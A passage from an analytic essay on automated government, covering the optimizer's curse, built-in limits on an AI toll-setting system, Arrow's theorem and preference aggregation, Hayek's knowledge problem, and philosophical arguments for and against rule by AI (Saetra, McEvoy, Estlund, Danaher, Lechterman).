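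- *V* × *t*² / (*t*² + 1).

If most traffic measures have made little difference, *t* might be 0.25. The correction then divides every estimate by 17, and the winner's estimate falls from 1.87 to 0.11.

This number is much more realistic, but dividing a positive number by 17 leaves it positive, so the system still acts. As a reader commented under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, the correction will usually lower what one should expect from a choice without changing the choice.

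To make the system stop intervening, its builders also have to count the expense and disruption of introducing a measure. Suppose these amount to 0.5 for any new measure. An intervention is then worthwhile only if its original estimate is above 8.5, which practically never happens with errors of this size. The correction is still needed, because a system that only subtracted 0.5 from its raw estimates would intervene in all but about one in 1,600 cases. Builders could also start from the assumption that measures of this kind do slight harm on average, if the record supports it.

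They can estimate *t* from the results of past measures or from the scatter of the 20 estimates. If the scatter is no greater than the errors alone would produce, the true values probably differ very little. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) describes a more elaborate method, which draws on many experiments and corrects some estimates more than others.

The argument suggests that automated government would have no limit on technological solutionism by default, but not that such a limit is impossible. A system that simply picks the option with the highest estimated value will almost always find something to do. Builders who know about the optimizer's curse can design the system to do nothing when no intervention would work.

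### When the remedy works

The correction does not help when an intervention works but nobody needed it. Suppose a street market slows traffic every Sunday, and the system correctly calculates that moving it would save drivers 2,000 hours a year. The correction would leave this estimate unchanged, because it does not overstate the benefit. If the system's objective is to reduce delay, it will still treat the market as a problem to be solved by moving it, even though the slow street may be part of the attraction for people who shop there.

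This is the kind of case Morozov has in mind, and it is the stronger half of the argument. The builders could add the market's value to the objective only if they had thought of it. A language model's output might well include the fact that people like the market, but this would change nothing if the rest of the system could use it only as another quantity to optimise.

The mistake can also come before the system makes any decision. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) list a "Solutionism Trap" among five errors that arise when designers fail to consider how technology and its social context are intertwined. Better estimates from a system built to minimise delay will not show whether the city should have built it, so someone has to be able to question the project itself.

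### Limits that people could build in

A legislature could reserve some subjects for itself. For example, New York's legislature could let a system set the toll but keep control of the zone's boundaries and the exemptions for disabled drivers. This works for political questions that legislators can foresee, but less well for those that arise from the decisions they have delegated, such as whether the system may triple the toll during the school run because parents have no choice but to pay.

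The law could deal with such surprises by obliging the system to refer certain questions back to people, but the system would have to recognise those questions. *AbstentionBench* found that models were unreliable on questions with no universally agreed answer, which are the ones a government would want back. Adding triggers that do not depend on the system's judgement would be safer. For example, any rise of more than $2 could go to the MTA's board, as could any decision that 5,000 residents had petitioned against.

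With an expiry date, the system's authority ends after a set period, such as five years, unless the legislature renews it, so the system stops even if nobody notices that anything is wrong. However, the legislature may renew it out of habit, or because the people who used to set the toll have retired and nobody else knows how to set it.

People could also set the system's goals, but doing so only once would not be enough, since "reduce delay", the goal that condemns the street market, is itself set by people. In the UOC interview, Innerarity calls for explicit human intervention, including political intervention, throughout an AI system's life cycle, which would let people change a goal once they saw its effects. *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (2019) would give computing a smaller role, supporting other ways of addressing social problems without supplanting them. A system in that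 role leaves the decision to people, so the argument about automated government does not apply to it.

A defender of the argument could say that all these limits put people back into the decision-making, and that this concedes step 4. That is partly right, but a system with an expiry date could still change the toll every hour for five years without anyone approving any of the prices. Each of those decisions would be fully automated, and the legislature would only have to keep the decision about whether to continue.

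Another reply is that human governments are solutionist too, so keeping humans in government is no guarantee against solutionism. Ministers, members of parliament and expert advisers were involved with the Dutch app, and they still changed the problem to fit the solution. Angel and Boyd (2024), in *Techno-legal Solutionism*, find similar thinking in American bills on children's safety online, which presume that companies could remedy bullying and mental distress by designing their products better.

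But human governments contain people who can object. Siffels and Sharon open by quoting one sceptic, Pieter van Boheemen, who asked, "If the app is the answer, then what is the actual question?" The app went ahead anyway. New York's toll had a more powerful opponent in Governor Hochul, who postponed it. Wise or not, her decision shows that someone in a human government can halt a project. In an automated government, this would be possible only if people designed the system to allow it.

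### Who can lift the limit

The obvious objection is that whoever sets a limit can also lift it. If the system can change its own rules, it can change an expiry date too. If the legislature controls the rules, the limit will last only as long as legislators want it to, and they will often have reasons to relax it. Suppose that traffic in Manhattan stops one December because the law caps the toll at $20. The company that runs the system can say, perhaps truthfully, that a $30 toll would have kept traffic moving. This repeats step 2, except that the failure is now a reason to loosen the limit. Ten such changes might each look sensible but together leave people very little to decide.

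The rejoinder is true of nearly every limit on government, so it proves less than it appears to. Parliaments can repeal their own laws, and most constitutions can be amended, but these laws and constitutions still restrain governments until they are changed. How well a limit holds depends on who has to agree to lift it and how long that takes. If the MTA could raise a cap on the toll by itself, the cap would be weak, since the MTA wants the revenue. The cap would be stronger if raising it took two votes of the legislature with an election in between. Constitutions and courts can make some limits even harder to remove.

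A limit that nobody could ever lift would be worse, because today's legislators would be deciding for New Yorkers in 2060, who might have good reasons to want something else. Legislators who can lift a limit can also tighten it after the system does something nobody foresaw.

A more serious danger is that the people with this power will come to depend on the system for evidence. If the only forecast of what a $30 toll would do comes from the system that proposed it, legislators will have little basis for judging the cap they vote on. New York could guard against this by keeping some staff who can forecast traffic and propose a toll without the system. But if the city had automated the work to save money, those staff would be an obvious target for cuts.

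## Why a machine needs goals that politics has not settled

A cap on the toll or an expiry date narrows what a system may do, but the system still needs a goal within those limits. The mathematician George Dantzig invented a standard method for finding the best plan under constraints, and he could apply it to military, economic or industrial planning by changing the names of the rows and columns. The method works only if someone sets a precise goal as the objective function, as The Ideas Letter's *The Cult of Optimization* explains, but in politics people are usually still arguing about the goal.

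The political scientists König and Wenzelburger argue against automated politics because they think algorithms can help a government reach its goals but should have no role in setting them.

### No answer key

A bank can train a system to predict which borrowers will default because it knows which past borrowers did. These known outcomes are the ground truth. König and Wenzelburger argue that political decisions have no ground truth. New York, for example, has no set of past tolls labeled right or wrong to train a system on. Scoring each toll by the well-being that followed would not solve this, because citizens disagree about what well-being is, and most decisions help some of them at the expense of others. On moral questions such as abortion, there may be no room for compromise.

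This argument predates the wide use of language models and now needs a qualification. A developer can train a language model without a ground truth by having people rate its answers and making highly rated ones more likely. Such a system can produce political decisions, even popular ones, but the raters' opinions have taken the place of the ground truth, and different raters would have produced a different system.

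König and Wenzelburger also point to the weak link between decisions and outcomes. If robberies fall, the government may not know whether its policy caused the drop, especially if the policy takes years to work. Better research methods would help with this, whether a minister or a machine decides. But citizens may not notice the drop, or may refuse to credit a party they dislike, and they may later turn against a policy they once supported. This makes public satisfaction a poor target. A system scored on it could, like a minister, do well through good publicity instead of good policy.

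The remaining limit on machines is novelty. A company that has made thousands of similar investments can learn from them and express most of its trade-offs in money. Governments often face situations that are new in some respect, and they have no obvious price for, say, the civil liberties people lose when police use software to predict crime. But a cabinet lacks precedents in new situations too, so novelty is a reason to prefer human decisions only if people handle it better than machines do.

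### Setting goals and reaching them

More importantly, König and Wenzelburger distinguish two kinds of learning. A machine-learning system gets better at meeting a fixed criterion, while democratic politics is about "finding out what the guiding goals should be in the first place". Their example is gender roles, which people have come to see very differently over the past century. A system built in 1920 to match people with suitable jobs might well have counted placing a married woman in an office as an error, and more data would have made it better at avoiding such placements.

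Algorithms are likely to be useful where goals are clear and stable and similar decisions recur. The US Food and Drug Administration has piloted a system that searches reports of harmful drug effects, and some Danish municipalities use algorithms to predict where elderly people will need help. Governments could also collect records of which policy instruments worked in which circumstances, much as medical researchers search large datasets for drug interactions. Employment policy only partly meets these conditions. Nearly everyone wants more jobs, so evidence about how a tax affects hiring is relevant, but people disagree about what to give up to create them.

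This division of labour is sensible, but the boundary is hard to maintain. König and Wenzelburger admit that ambiguity returns when officials turn an agreed goal into a quantity, as with the two possible objective functions for New York's toll. People also care about how a goal is reached. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, compares three uses of AI. Hardly anyone objects to the first, predicting when a machine will need repair. The second is helping pupils learn more, which most people want, but many would object to a system that tracks children's behaviour and friendships to achieve this. The third is making "better" political decisions, where people do not even agree on what "better" means.

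Rehak concludes that expecting apolitical solutions from AI is circular, because people have to settle the politics before the system can optimise. This is true of systems with an explicit objective function. A language model can suggest a road toll, for example, without being given one, but the toll still takes a certain amount from drivers for the benefit of other people, and nobody has debated that trade-off.

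### Three schemes and three rules

Suppose New York is considering three schemes. X is a low toll, Y is a high toll, and Z is a high toll with a discount for people who drive in to work at night. Everyone agrees on how well off each scheme would leave three groups of equal size:

| Scheme | Night workers | Subway riders | Manhattan residents | Sum | Lowest score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
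| X | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Y | 4 | 16 | 16 | 36 | 4 | 1,024 |
| Z | 8 | 12 | 12 | 32 | 8 | 1,152 |

The system will choose Y if it maximises the sum, X if it maximises the score of the worst-off group, and Z if it maximises the product, which rewards a high total but penalises inequality. The data are the same in each case, so the choice of rule determines the outcome.

All three rules have serious defenders. Utilitarians add up well-being because they think a gain counts the same whoever receives it. The philosopher John Rawls gave priority to the worst off, and the product comes from John Nash's theory of bargaining. A night worker and a subway rider could understand these arguments and still want different rules.

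The scores also depend on a choice of scale. If the analysts decide that they have undervalued the night workers' well-being and double that group's scores, all three schemes have a sum of 40. The lowest scores become 10 for X, 8 for Y and 12 for Z, so the rule of choosing the scheme with the highest lowest score now favours Z instead of X. The product still favours Z, because doubling one group's scores doubles every product. But the ranking by product can change if the scale starts at a different point. If the analysts instead add 10 to every original score, Y wins with 9,464, against 8,712 for Z and 8,000 for X. Psychologists might help to compare how people feel, but the choice of scale also reflects a judgement about how much each group should count.

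*In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (Shalizi, 2012) explains that Soviet planners had the same difficulty. To find the best plan for an economy, they needed to know how many extra diapers would make up for one towel fewer. The mathematician Leonid Kantorovich avoided this problem by maximising output in fixed proportions, but somebody still had to choose the proportions. A company can compare towels and diapers by the profit they bring in, but a government planning a whole economy has no equivalent measure, because profit is a claim on the rest of the economy and it makes little sense for an economy to maximise its claims on itself.

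### What Arrow's theorem does and does not show

The city could avoid the problem of scales by asking people only to rank the options. Suppose three voters rank no toll, a $9 toll and a $15 toll as follows:

- Ann: no toll, then $9, then $15.
- Ben: $9, then $15, then no toll.
- Cal: $15, then no toll, then $9.

Ann and Cal prefer no toll to $9, Ann and Ben prefer $9 to $15, and Ben and Cal prefer $15 to no toll. Each option loses to another by two votes to one, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. If the chair holds two votes, with the winner of the first going into the second, the order decides the result. If the first vote is between no toll and $9, no toll wins and then loses to $15. If the first vote is between $9 and $15, $9 wins and then loses to no toll.

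The economist Kenneth Arrow, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), showed that the trouble goes beyond majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* gives his conditions for a procedure that combines individual rankings into a collective one:

- **Unrestricted domain:** the procedure can handle any coherent rankings that people might have.
- **Weak Pareto:** if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
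- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the collective ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no individual whose strict preferences the collective ranking always follows.

Arrow's theorem shows that when at least two people rank at least three options, no procedure that always produces a consistent collective ranking can meet all four conditions.

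A points system avoids circles but can still break a condition. In one such system, each voter's first choice gets two points and the second choice gets one. Three voters rank $9 first, $15 second and no toll last, while two rank $15 first, no toll second and $9 last. The $15 toll wins by 7 points to 6. If the two voters move no toll to the bottom of their lists, the $9 toll wins by 8 points to 7, although nobody has changed their mind about whether $9 is better than $15.

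Arrow was writing about voting and markets, but his theorem applies to any procedure of this kind, whether clerks count paper ballots or an AI system reads everyone's messages. It therefore does not show that people should decide instead of machines. It also does not show that reasonable collective decisions are impossible. If an odd number of people vote, and each has a favourite toll and likes other tolls less the further they are from it in either direction, majority voting produces no circle. Cal breaks this pattern because he would rather have no toll than a half-measure. Morreau (2025) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that no other ordering of the three options would make all the voters fit the pattern.

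The theorem also does not apply to a procedure that uses information about how strongly people feel. But such a procedure needs something like the scores for the three schemes, and people can again disagree about the scale.

The theorem shows that complete information about everyone's preferences is not always enough to compute what the people want. In the example, the city knows exactly what Ann, Ben and Cal want, but there is no majority will to compute, so someone has to choose a procedure before a system can produce a result.

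### Hayek and the scattered facts

Planners also need facts. In the debate about whether a socialist government could plan an economy, Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that no central authority could ever gather the facts it needs. Much useful knowledge, he wrote, concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as an idle machine or a ship with space in its hold. Such facts change quickly, and statistics leave them out by lumping together things that differ in location or quality. Prices let people use this knowledge without anyone having to collect it. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without having to know why it is scarce.

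New York's toll works in a similar way. If the city rationed trips with permits, officials would have to judge who needed to drive. With a toll, a plumber carrying heavy pipes pays, someone who could easily take the train leaves the car at home, and the MTA does not need to know their reasons. But a banker may also pay $9 for a trip he barely cares about, while a cleaner gives up one she needs. As Shalizi says, a market responds to people's needs only as far as they have money, so using one is also a choice of values.

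In the best recent reply to Hayek, *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economists Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI can turn local knowledge into data that a headquarters can copy, and can help the headquarters process more of it. A shopkeeper may once have known best which customers liked peppermint ice cream, but Walmart can now work this out centrally from sales records.

Their model has a headquarters and *N* local managers, and the headquarters can coordinate the operations of only *K* managers at a time. Let λ be the number of times larger the return on extra effort becomes under central coordination, and α the share of the ordinary return that a manager could get without the headquarters. If local knowledge can move to the centre and the managers are alike, central ownership produces more value whenever:

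- λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

With ten managers and an α of 0.5, a headquarters that can coordinate only two of them needs a λ above about 8. If AI lets it coordinate all ten, a λ above about 1.6 is enough.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that machines may continue to struggle with rare situations and unusual preferences. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that much hard-to-share knowledge is already at headquarters, so AI could instead help local managers do without headquarters. He also has "quibbles" with the leap from a model of firms to conclusions about Hayek and socialism. This reservation matters even more for politics, because the managers and headquarters in the model divide a common surplus, while a city has to decide what counts as a surplus.

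Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* objects that some knowledge does not exist until people act. Sony's surveys found no demand for a tape player that could not record, but the company launched the Walkman in 1979 and people wanted it. This is a good reason not to rely on surveys, but a central system could also run experiments. New York, for example, could test a $12 toll for six months and see what drivers do.

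Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, compares planning and markets in simulations, using a loss score that combines eleven things, including unmet demand, inequality, corruption and environmental damage. The computational planner had an average loss of 0.10 in the main runs, against 0.27 for the better of two simulated markets. But Fernández Salguero warns that the design favours the planner. Only the planner used the data on which industries supply which, about 41% of industries in a typical simulated economy had no firm, and the planner's score for violating rights was fixed at zero. The planner won under every set of weights tested, but someone still had to decide which eleven things to count.

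Hayek's argument is therefore weaker than it was, at least for facts that leave a trace in data. The objection that planning takes too much computing is also weaker. Shalizi estimated in 2012 that a single optimal plan for 12 million products in 1,000 places would take about a thousand years to compute, and better computers and algorithms can shorten this. But the planner would still have to decide how much products are worth relative to each other, such as how many diapers are worth a towel.

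### Wicked problems

In 1973, Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, two professors at Berkeley, described a kind of problem that combines missing knowledge with disagreement. Their article *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* calls a problem "tame" if it is clear what the problem is and when someone has solved it, as with an equation or a chess puzzle. They thought that nearly all public policy problems were "wicked". People cannot fully describe a wicked problem without already leaning towards a solution. For example, someone who blames poverty on a weak economy will want a different remedy from someone who blames it on poor training. The work also has no clear end, and solutions are better or worse rather than true or false. Every attempt has lasting consequences, so a city cannot build a freeway just to see how it works.

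The best reply is that some problems are more wicked than others. New York would find it hard to remove a freeway, but it can lower a toll within weeks. Simulations and trials can also reveal some consequences before a city commits to a policy. They will not settle what the problem is, and that open question is close to what Innerarity calls ambiguity.

Rittel and Webber were writing about human planners, so wicked problems are a reason to be wary of handing decisions to experts of any kind. The usual alternative is to have people debate them. Fourie (2025), in *Deciding How to Respond*, recommends this for policy on AI itself, because the questions are complex, ambiguous and contested. A language model might help with such a debate by describing the problem in several rival ways.

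### Learning the goals from people

If politicians cannot agree on the goals, a system could perhaps learn them from the public, but someone would still have to decide whose preferences to use, when to measure them and how to combine them. A language model could interview every New Yorker about the toll, and researchers are already testing how well AI can predict people's preferences, but these decisions would remain even if the predictions were perfect.

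Suppose the city chooses the scheme with the highest sum of scores, but now includes a fourth group of the same size, commuters from New Jersey. They would score 12 under X, 2 under Y and 6 under Z. The sums become 42 for X and 38 for each of the others, so the low toll wins instead of the high one. Even if the system reported the commuters' preferences accurately, the city would still have to decide whether to count them. The same question arises for children and for people who have yet to move to the city.

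Preferences also change. The driver who opposed any toll in January and accepted one in June would have given the system a different goal each time. Shalizi argues that even people who all agree on a plan are guessing whether they will like the result, so they need a way to give feedback as it takes effect. A system could keep surveying them, but its decisions would affect their answers. If a high toll leads people to sell their cars, some of them will probably come to like the toll. The system's goal would then have to specify whether to satisfy the preferences people had before the decision or the ones they have because of it, and no survey can answer that.

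Combining the preferences runs into Arrow's theorem and the dispute over scales again. It also gives people a reason to exaggerate. The night workers' true scores are 10 for X, 4 for Y and 8 for Z. If they report 14, 0 and 7 instead, and the other two original groups are honest, X wins with 34 points, against 32 for Y and 31 for Z. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that people can sometimes do better by adjusting their answers to what they expect others to say, under any procedure that has at least three possible outcomes, doesn't leave the result to chance and doesn't give one person control. A system that watched what people did would be harder to fool than one that asked them, but people who knew about it could change their behaviour too.

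The system could ask people which rule it should use, but they may disagree about that too, and it would then need another rule to combine their answers. Legislatures face the same regress and stop it with an existing procedure. In New York, for example, legislators vote, and the losers mostly accept the result because they can try again later. Legislatures could also stop the regress for a machine by voting on its objective function.

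Setting a machine's goals would be a political choice, but a harder one than it sounds. Shalizi points out that citizens could vote on a summary of an economic plan, but whoever filled in the details would still be making choices about values. Legislators also sometimes agree on a law because it is vague. A member who cared only about traffic and one who cared only about the subway could both vote for a toll that promised to help with each. If they had to decide first how many dollars for the subway were worth an hour of delay, they might never have passed the law. A language model could work from the vague law, as the MTA's board does, but the way it weighed subway funding against delay would then depend on its training, and no legislator would have voted for that weighting.

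### Ignorance and disagreement

If New York had all the facts, it would no longer face Hayek's problem of scattered facts, the lack of precedents, or the uncertainty about what made robberies fall. These limits are about knowledge, and AI can reduce them. But even with all the facts, people would disagree about which of the three schemes is best, whether New Jersey commuters should count, and whether to go by the preferences people have before a decision or after it.

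In practice, disagreements about forecasts and disagreements about goals are often mixed. Some opponents of the toll may doubt that it will make the buses faster, and they could change their minds if it did. Better evidence would probably settle more political arguments than people expect, because people often defend a mistaken forecast as if it were a principle. It would not settle an argument between a night worker and a subway rider who already agree on the forecasts but have different goals.

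Human rulers have no advantage over machines in such disagreements, since they have no further fact to consult either. But a machine could not take the politics out of the choice, because its objective function or its training would favour one side. This would not hold if there were a correct way to weigh the night worker's interests against the subway rider's, because their disagreement would then be a kind of ignorance too.

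## The philosophical case for rule by a better machine, and the replies

Suppose there is a correct way to weigh the night worker's interests against the subway rider's, and a machine has found it. Or suppose, more modestly, that a machine reliably picks better policies than any minister, whatever goals people give it. Either would remove the epistemic obstacle. Philosophers have used cases like these to ask whether people would still have a reason to refuse rule by the machine.

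### The magical decision box

Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, imagines a society that finds a box of unknown origin. People give the box goals and constraints, and it returns policies. It clearly beats human experts in rigorous tests, and nobody has found a major error, but nobody can work out how it reaches its decisions.

Henrik Sætra, who later wrote with Selinger about techno-solutionism, thinks a society could have good reason to use such a machine. He has three premises:

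1. A society should judge policies by its fundamental moral values, and the first purpose of politics is to find out what those values are.
2. It should implement the policies that come out best.
3. In certain areas of science, engineering and complex social and economic questions, AI is better than people at finding and enacting the best policies.

He provisionally concludes that AI should have the power to make policy. The defence is "shallow" partly because he sets aside bias, privacy and discrimination. He also assumes the third premise, and says readers can treat his paper as "null and void" until AI is that good.

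In this technocracy, people still decide what a good society is, and the machine decides only how to get there. But unless people settle every trade-off between their goals in advance, such as the one between traffic and subway funding, the machine will settle some of them.

### Five objections and Sætra's answers

Aristotle thought humans were political animals who flourish by governing themselves. If so, better policies might not make up for the loss of self-government. Sætra replies that Aristotle may have ranked the philosopher's life above the statesman's, and that most people already leave policy to officials. He expects participation to grow, because a debate about basic values is easier to join than one about tax schedules. One of his models is WeBuildAI, a project whose participants helped design the algorithm for a food donation service. The service became more efficient and seemed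 fairer to them. This is encouraging, but if people form their views by discussing particular choices, like the driver who changed her mind about the toll, a politics of values alone could have little substance.

The second objection is that people will not regard a government as legitimate if they have no part in it. Sætra answers that everyone would be equally free to debate values and equally shut out of policymaking. He adds that Hobbes based legitimacy on the security a government provides, and that some theorists value democracy only for its results. These replies show that there are other theories of legitimacy, but not that the participatory one is wrong. The objection, as he words it, is also a prediction about public opinion, and a government could be popular and still have no right to rule.

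Sætra has an easier time answering the claim that computers should not make decisions that affect people's wellbeing because they are not moral beings. Taken literally, this would ban brake assistance in cars. He adds that a machine that cannot be moral cannot be corrupt either, and that it may be enough for it to follow human ethical codes. A critic could narrow the claim to decisions about whose interests come first, which brake assistance does not make. Sætra thinks the real issue is who takes responsibility.

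On transparency, Sætra points out that politicians often cannot follow their economists' calculations, so they judge the advice by its results. A society could judge an opaque AI system the same way. This would work for a toll, since traffic counts show its effects within weeks, but much less well for a school reform whose results take twenty years to appear. Sætra also claims that AI is transparent as long as nobody hides anything, but that definition is too loose, because a system can be fully disclosed and still be impossible to understand.

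Finally, somebody has to be accountable. Sætra suggests holding the producers legally responsible, or appointing a human council to direct and supervise the machine. The council seems better, because a company can pay damages but voters cannot remove it from office. But the council's members would have to supervise a system whose reasoning is assumed to be beyond them. Sætra accepts that few people could do this, and calls public education a vital precondition.

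His defence therefore depends on safeguards. Above all, people must keep democratic control of society's fundamental goals. They must also be able to monitor the system, step in when it fails and scale it back. He mentions the Covid-19 pandemic, which disrupted many models trained on normal behaviour.

He makes a larger concession about the machine's origin. If the box were a mystical object, he says, no particular group would have a reason to object to its rule. But giving power to a real AI system also gives some to the people who made it, and most of them want to make a profit. The thought experiment therefore depends heavily on the box's unknown origin, which removes the people citizens would have most reason to distrust.

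### A duty to consult

The technology ethicist Fiona McEvoy argues, more modestly, that if engineers develop an ethical AI system that provably makes better political decisions than people do, governments will have a moral obligation to refer to it.

McEvoy starts from the philosopher Jason Brennan's *competence principle*, which presumes that it is unjust to take away people's lives, liberty or property, or to seriously harm their prospects, through decisions made incompetently or in bad faith. She adds that officials owe the public the best available methods as well as their best efforts. Much of her evidence concerns human error. For example, the Gates Foundation spent $1.7 billion creating small schools after a study found that the best schools in Pennsylvania tended to be small. The worst schools also tended to be small, because results vary more when there are fewer pupils.

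An obligation to refer to an AI system is much weaker than an obligation to obey it. A governor who reads the system's case for a $15 toll, takes it seriously and still chooses $9 has met the obligation to refer to it. McEvoy says she is not arguing for AI to take over all of government.

Her argument may require officials to obey the machine rather than just consult it. If officials must use the best method, they can consult the machine and decide for themselves only if that works better than obeying it. Suppose the system is right about 90 out of 100 yes-or-no decisions. A governor who overrides it 20 times at random will, on average, reverse 18 good decisions and 2 bad ones, leaving 74 right. If she can recognise some of its mistakes, and 8 of the 12 decisions she reverses are wrong, 94 will be right. Overriding the system improves the results only if more than half of the reversed decisions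 were mistakes, so any override of a flawless system makes them worse.

Brennan's principle by itself requires only competence, so a competent legislature satisfies it even if a machine would do better. McEvoy's duty to consult therefore rests mainly on her own addition about the best methods, and anyone who wants to keep the governor's right to disagree with an excellent machine will need a reason other than results.

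The word "provably" is also a problem. McEvoy suggests using simulations to compare a decision with its alternatives, but admits that people would still have to agree on which outcome was best. She replies that if the best outcome is hard to identify, any meaningful damage done by the system must be hard to identify too. That does not follow, because a night worker who has lost her job may be quite sure that the toll did damage, even if other people think it was worth it.

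She is more persuasive on learning from mistakes, since engineers could use one error to correct every copy of a system, while politicians often repeat past mistakes. But accountability also lets citizens demand reasons from a government and vote it out.

*Machine Advisors* (Špecián, 2024) describes how an assembly could consult language models without having to obey them. Members would question the models instead of human experts, then debate and vote as they do now, which would leave the assembly in charge, at least formally. The models would be available at any hour, could explain technical terms and could combine several disciplines. Špecián worries less about invented facts than about models imposing their values through what they emphasise, and suggests having several models argue against each other.

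### What makes the machine boss?

In *Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund (2007) gives a reason to refuse rule by those who know best, even if they would rule well. He accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do, but denies that this gives them a right to rule: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He calls the step from knowing best to being in charge the *expert/boss fallacy*. A doctor may know which operation a patient needs, but the right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent.

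Most people have never consented to their government, so Estlund needs another source of authority. He proposes that a justification for political power must be acceptable from every *qualified* point of view. The view that one's own race should rule others doesn't qualify, but many views that are merely mistaken do. Estlund says that even if the pope had direct access to God's will, it would not follow that a state could coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine.

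Results still matter to Estlund. If only fairness counted, a state could replace elections with coin tosses, which give everyone an equal chance. He compares democracy to a jury trial. Even a wrong verdict binds the jailer, partly because trials are reasonably good at finding the truth. Estlund thinks democracy has authority because it does better than chance and is more accurate than any other generally acceptable procedure.

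Sætra's argument needs another premise to meet this objection. Even if a society should have the best policies and AI is best at finding them, that does not establish a right to impose them. Estlund already grants the expertise, so making the machine more accurate does not answer him.

But a machine could perhaps pass Estlund's test where human experts fail. No sensible person doubts that computers beat people at chess. If the box's traffic forecasts came true for twenty years, it might become unreasonable to doubt those too, and Estlund's theory would seem to favour using the box for such questions. That record would not help with the choice between the three toll schemes, because anyone who rejects how the box weighs the night workers' interests also rejects the scoring that makes it look successful.

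The economist Bryan Caplan criticized Estlund's argument in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006). He wrote that "because I know best" is a more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us", and he suspected that Estlund's test assumes the value of democracy in order to prove it. The first point is a little unfair, since a majority can also say that everyone had an equal vote. The second is harder to dismiss, because some apparently reasonable people reject democracy too, and Estlund has to explain why their objections do not defeat it.

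Brennan has a different reply, which Caplan admires in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*. He argues that even if expertise gives nobody a right to rule, incompetence may be a reason to keep someone from ruling. This could count against letting badly informed voters rule, but it does not justify giving their power to a machine.

### The threat of algocracy

John Danaher adapts Estlund's worry about experts to algorithms. In Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), an algocracy is a system in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so limit how people can take part. It need not involve a machine seizing power, and officials may still sign everything. His argument is short:

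1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to participate in them and understand them.
2. Growing reliance on algocratic systems limits both participation and understanding.
3. Such reliance therefore threatens legitimacy.

Danaher illustrates the second premise with Amazon's warehouses. Software puts each item wherever there is space, so unrelated products end up side by side, and workers need an algorithm to find anything. They understand what the arrangement is for but could not run it themselves. He fears that public decisions will come to depend on algorithms in the same way, as one useful system after another is adopted.

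A general explanation is not enough for him. If the state uses an algorithm to select people for tax audits, those people should be able to examine the factors it uses, not just hear that it finds likely cheats. He thinks this follows from respecting citizens as moral equals. Secrecy laws, the difficulty of interpreting machine learning and the layering of programs on top of one another make such scrutiny hard to achieve.

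Danaher does not recommend scrapping the systems, because they may catch more tax evaders and be less biased than officials. But he finds problems with every way of keeping people involved. Human reviewers would need experts to interpret the system, and those experts could become a new elite. Drugs or implants that improve human thinking are speculative and might not improve it enough. Citizens could record what officials do, but recordings would not help them understand an algorithm.

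They could also have AI assistants of their own. Danaher objects that relying on an assistant is not the same as understanding, and adds that strong chess players were sometimes bad partners for a computer because they second-guessed it too often. Language models have made this option better than it looked in 2016, since a driver can now question one about her toll in ordinary language for as long as she likes. But a fluent explanation may not match the process that produced the decision, and she would have to trust the assistant as well.

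Danaher's objection would apply even to a flawless machine. But he thinks legitimacy depends on both results and procedures, so a large enough improvement in results could outweigh the loss of understanding.

### Bots, data and a perfect ruler

Lechterman, in *The Perfect Politician*, compares three ways to automate politics, which leave citizens progressively less to do.

The first is César Hidalgo's idea of giving each citizen a personal bot that would learn its owner's views and negotiate with other people's bots over legislation. The philosopher Theodore Lechterman treats this as a way to reduce or replace the role of politicians. In *Augmented Democracy*, Hidalgo more cautiously proposes unofficial experiments in which a "digital twin" predicts how its owner would vote on a bill. Owners would choose the algorithm from an open market and correct its mistakes. He thinks direct democracy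 fails mainly because people lack time. When Madrid let residents help decide how to spend €30 million, only a few proposals received more than a few dozen votes. Gudino, Grandi and Hidalgo, in *Large language models (LLMs) as agents for augmented democracy*, have since tested how well language models predict such choices.

Lechterman doubts that politicians merely process preferences. Politicians also negotiate, exercise judgement and call on expertise. They have to compete for everyone's approval, whereas bots might favour citizens with more time and education to train them.

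Jamie Susskind's *data democracy* would supplement or replace voting with the data people generate as they travel, shop and search. In an essay in the Berggruen Institute's *Weekend Roundup*, Susskind also imagines AI systems voting hundreds or thousands of times a day on each citizen's behalf. This could be called democratic because the systems would represent everyone, not only those who turn up to vote. Susskind does not simply endorse the idea, and says that more democracy is not always better. Lechterman objects that people's impulse purchases and late-night scrolling may reveal their weaknesses rather than their values. Some preferences are also hateful, even if they are measured accurately. Both proposals neglect public debate, as does the "democracy of recommendations" that Innerarity criticises.

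Lechterman's third case avoids these problems and describes a much stronger kind of algocracy than Danaher's. His *algocrat* would read everything ever digitised, then govern by its own judgement of justice and the common good. It would know what citizens wanted but decide for itself which preferences deserved weight.

If democracy is valuable because it protects rights, keeps the peace and makes people prosperous, an AI ruler (an "algocrat") that did all this better would be preferable to it. Lechterman says that people who defend democracy by its results would then be morally obliged to hand over power to the algocrat. They can point to bias, hacking and manipulation in existing AI, but these objections no longer apply once those faults are fixed.

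Other philosophers defend democracy as part of a society of equals. A king's power implies that some people are worthier than others, but the algocrat's power need not, because the algocrat is not a person, does not live among its subjects and has no desire for luxury. All citizens would be equally powerless, so Lechterman thinks the argument from equality may fail too. This seems right for a machine that nobody controls, but a company that could change the algocrat's settings would have the kind of superior position that egalitarians object to.

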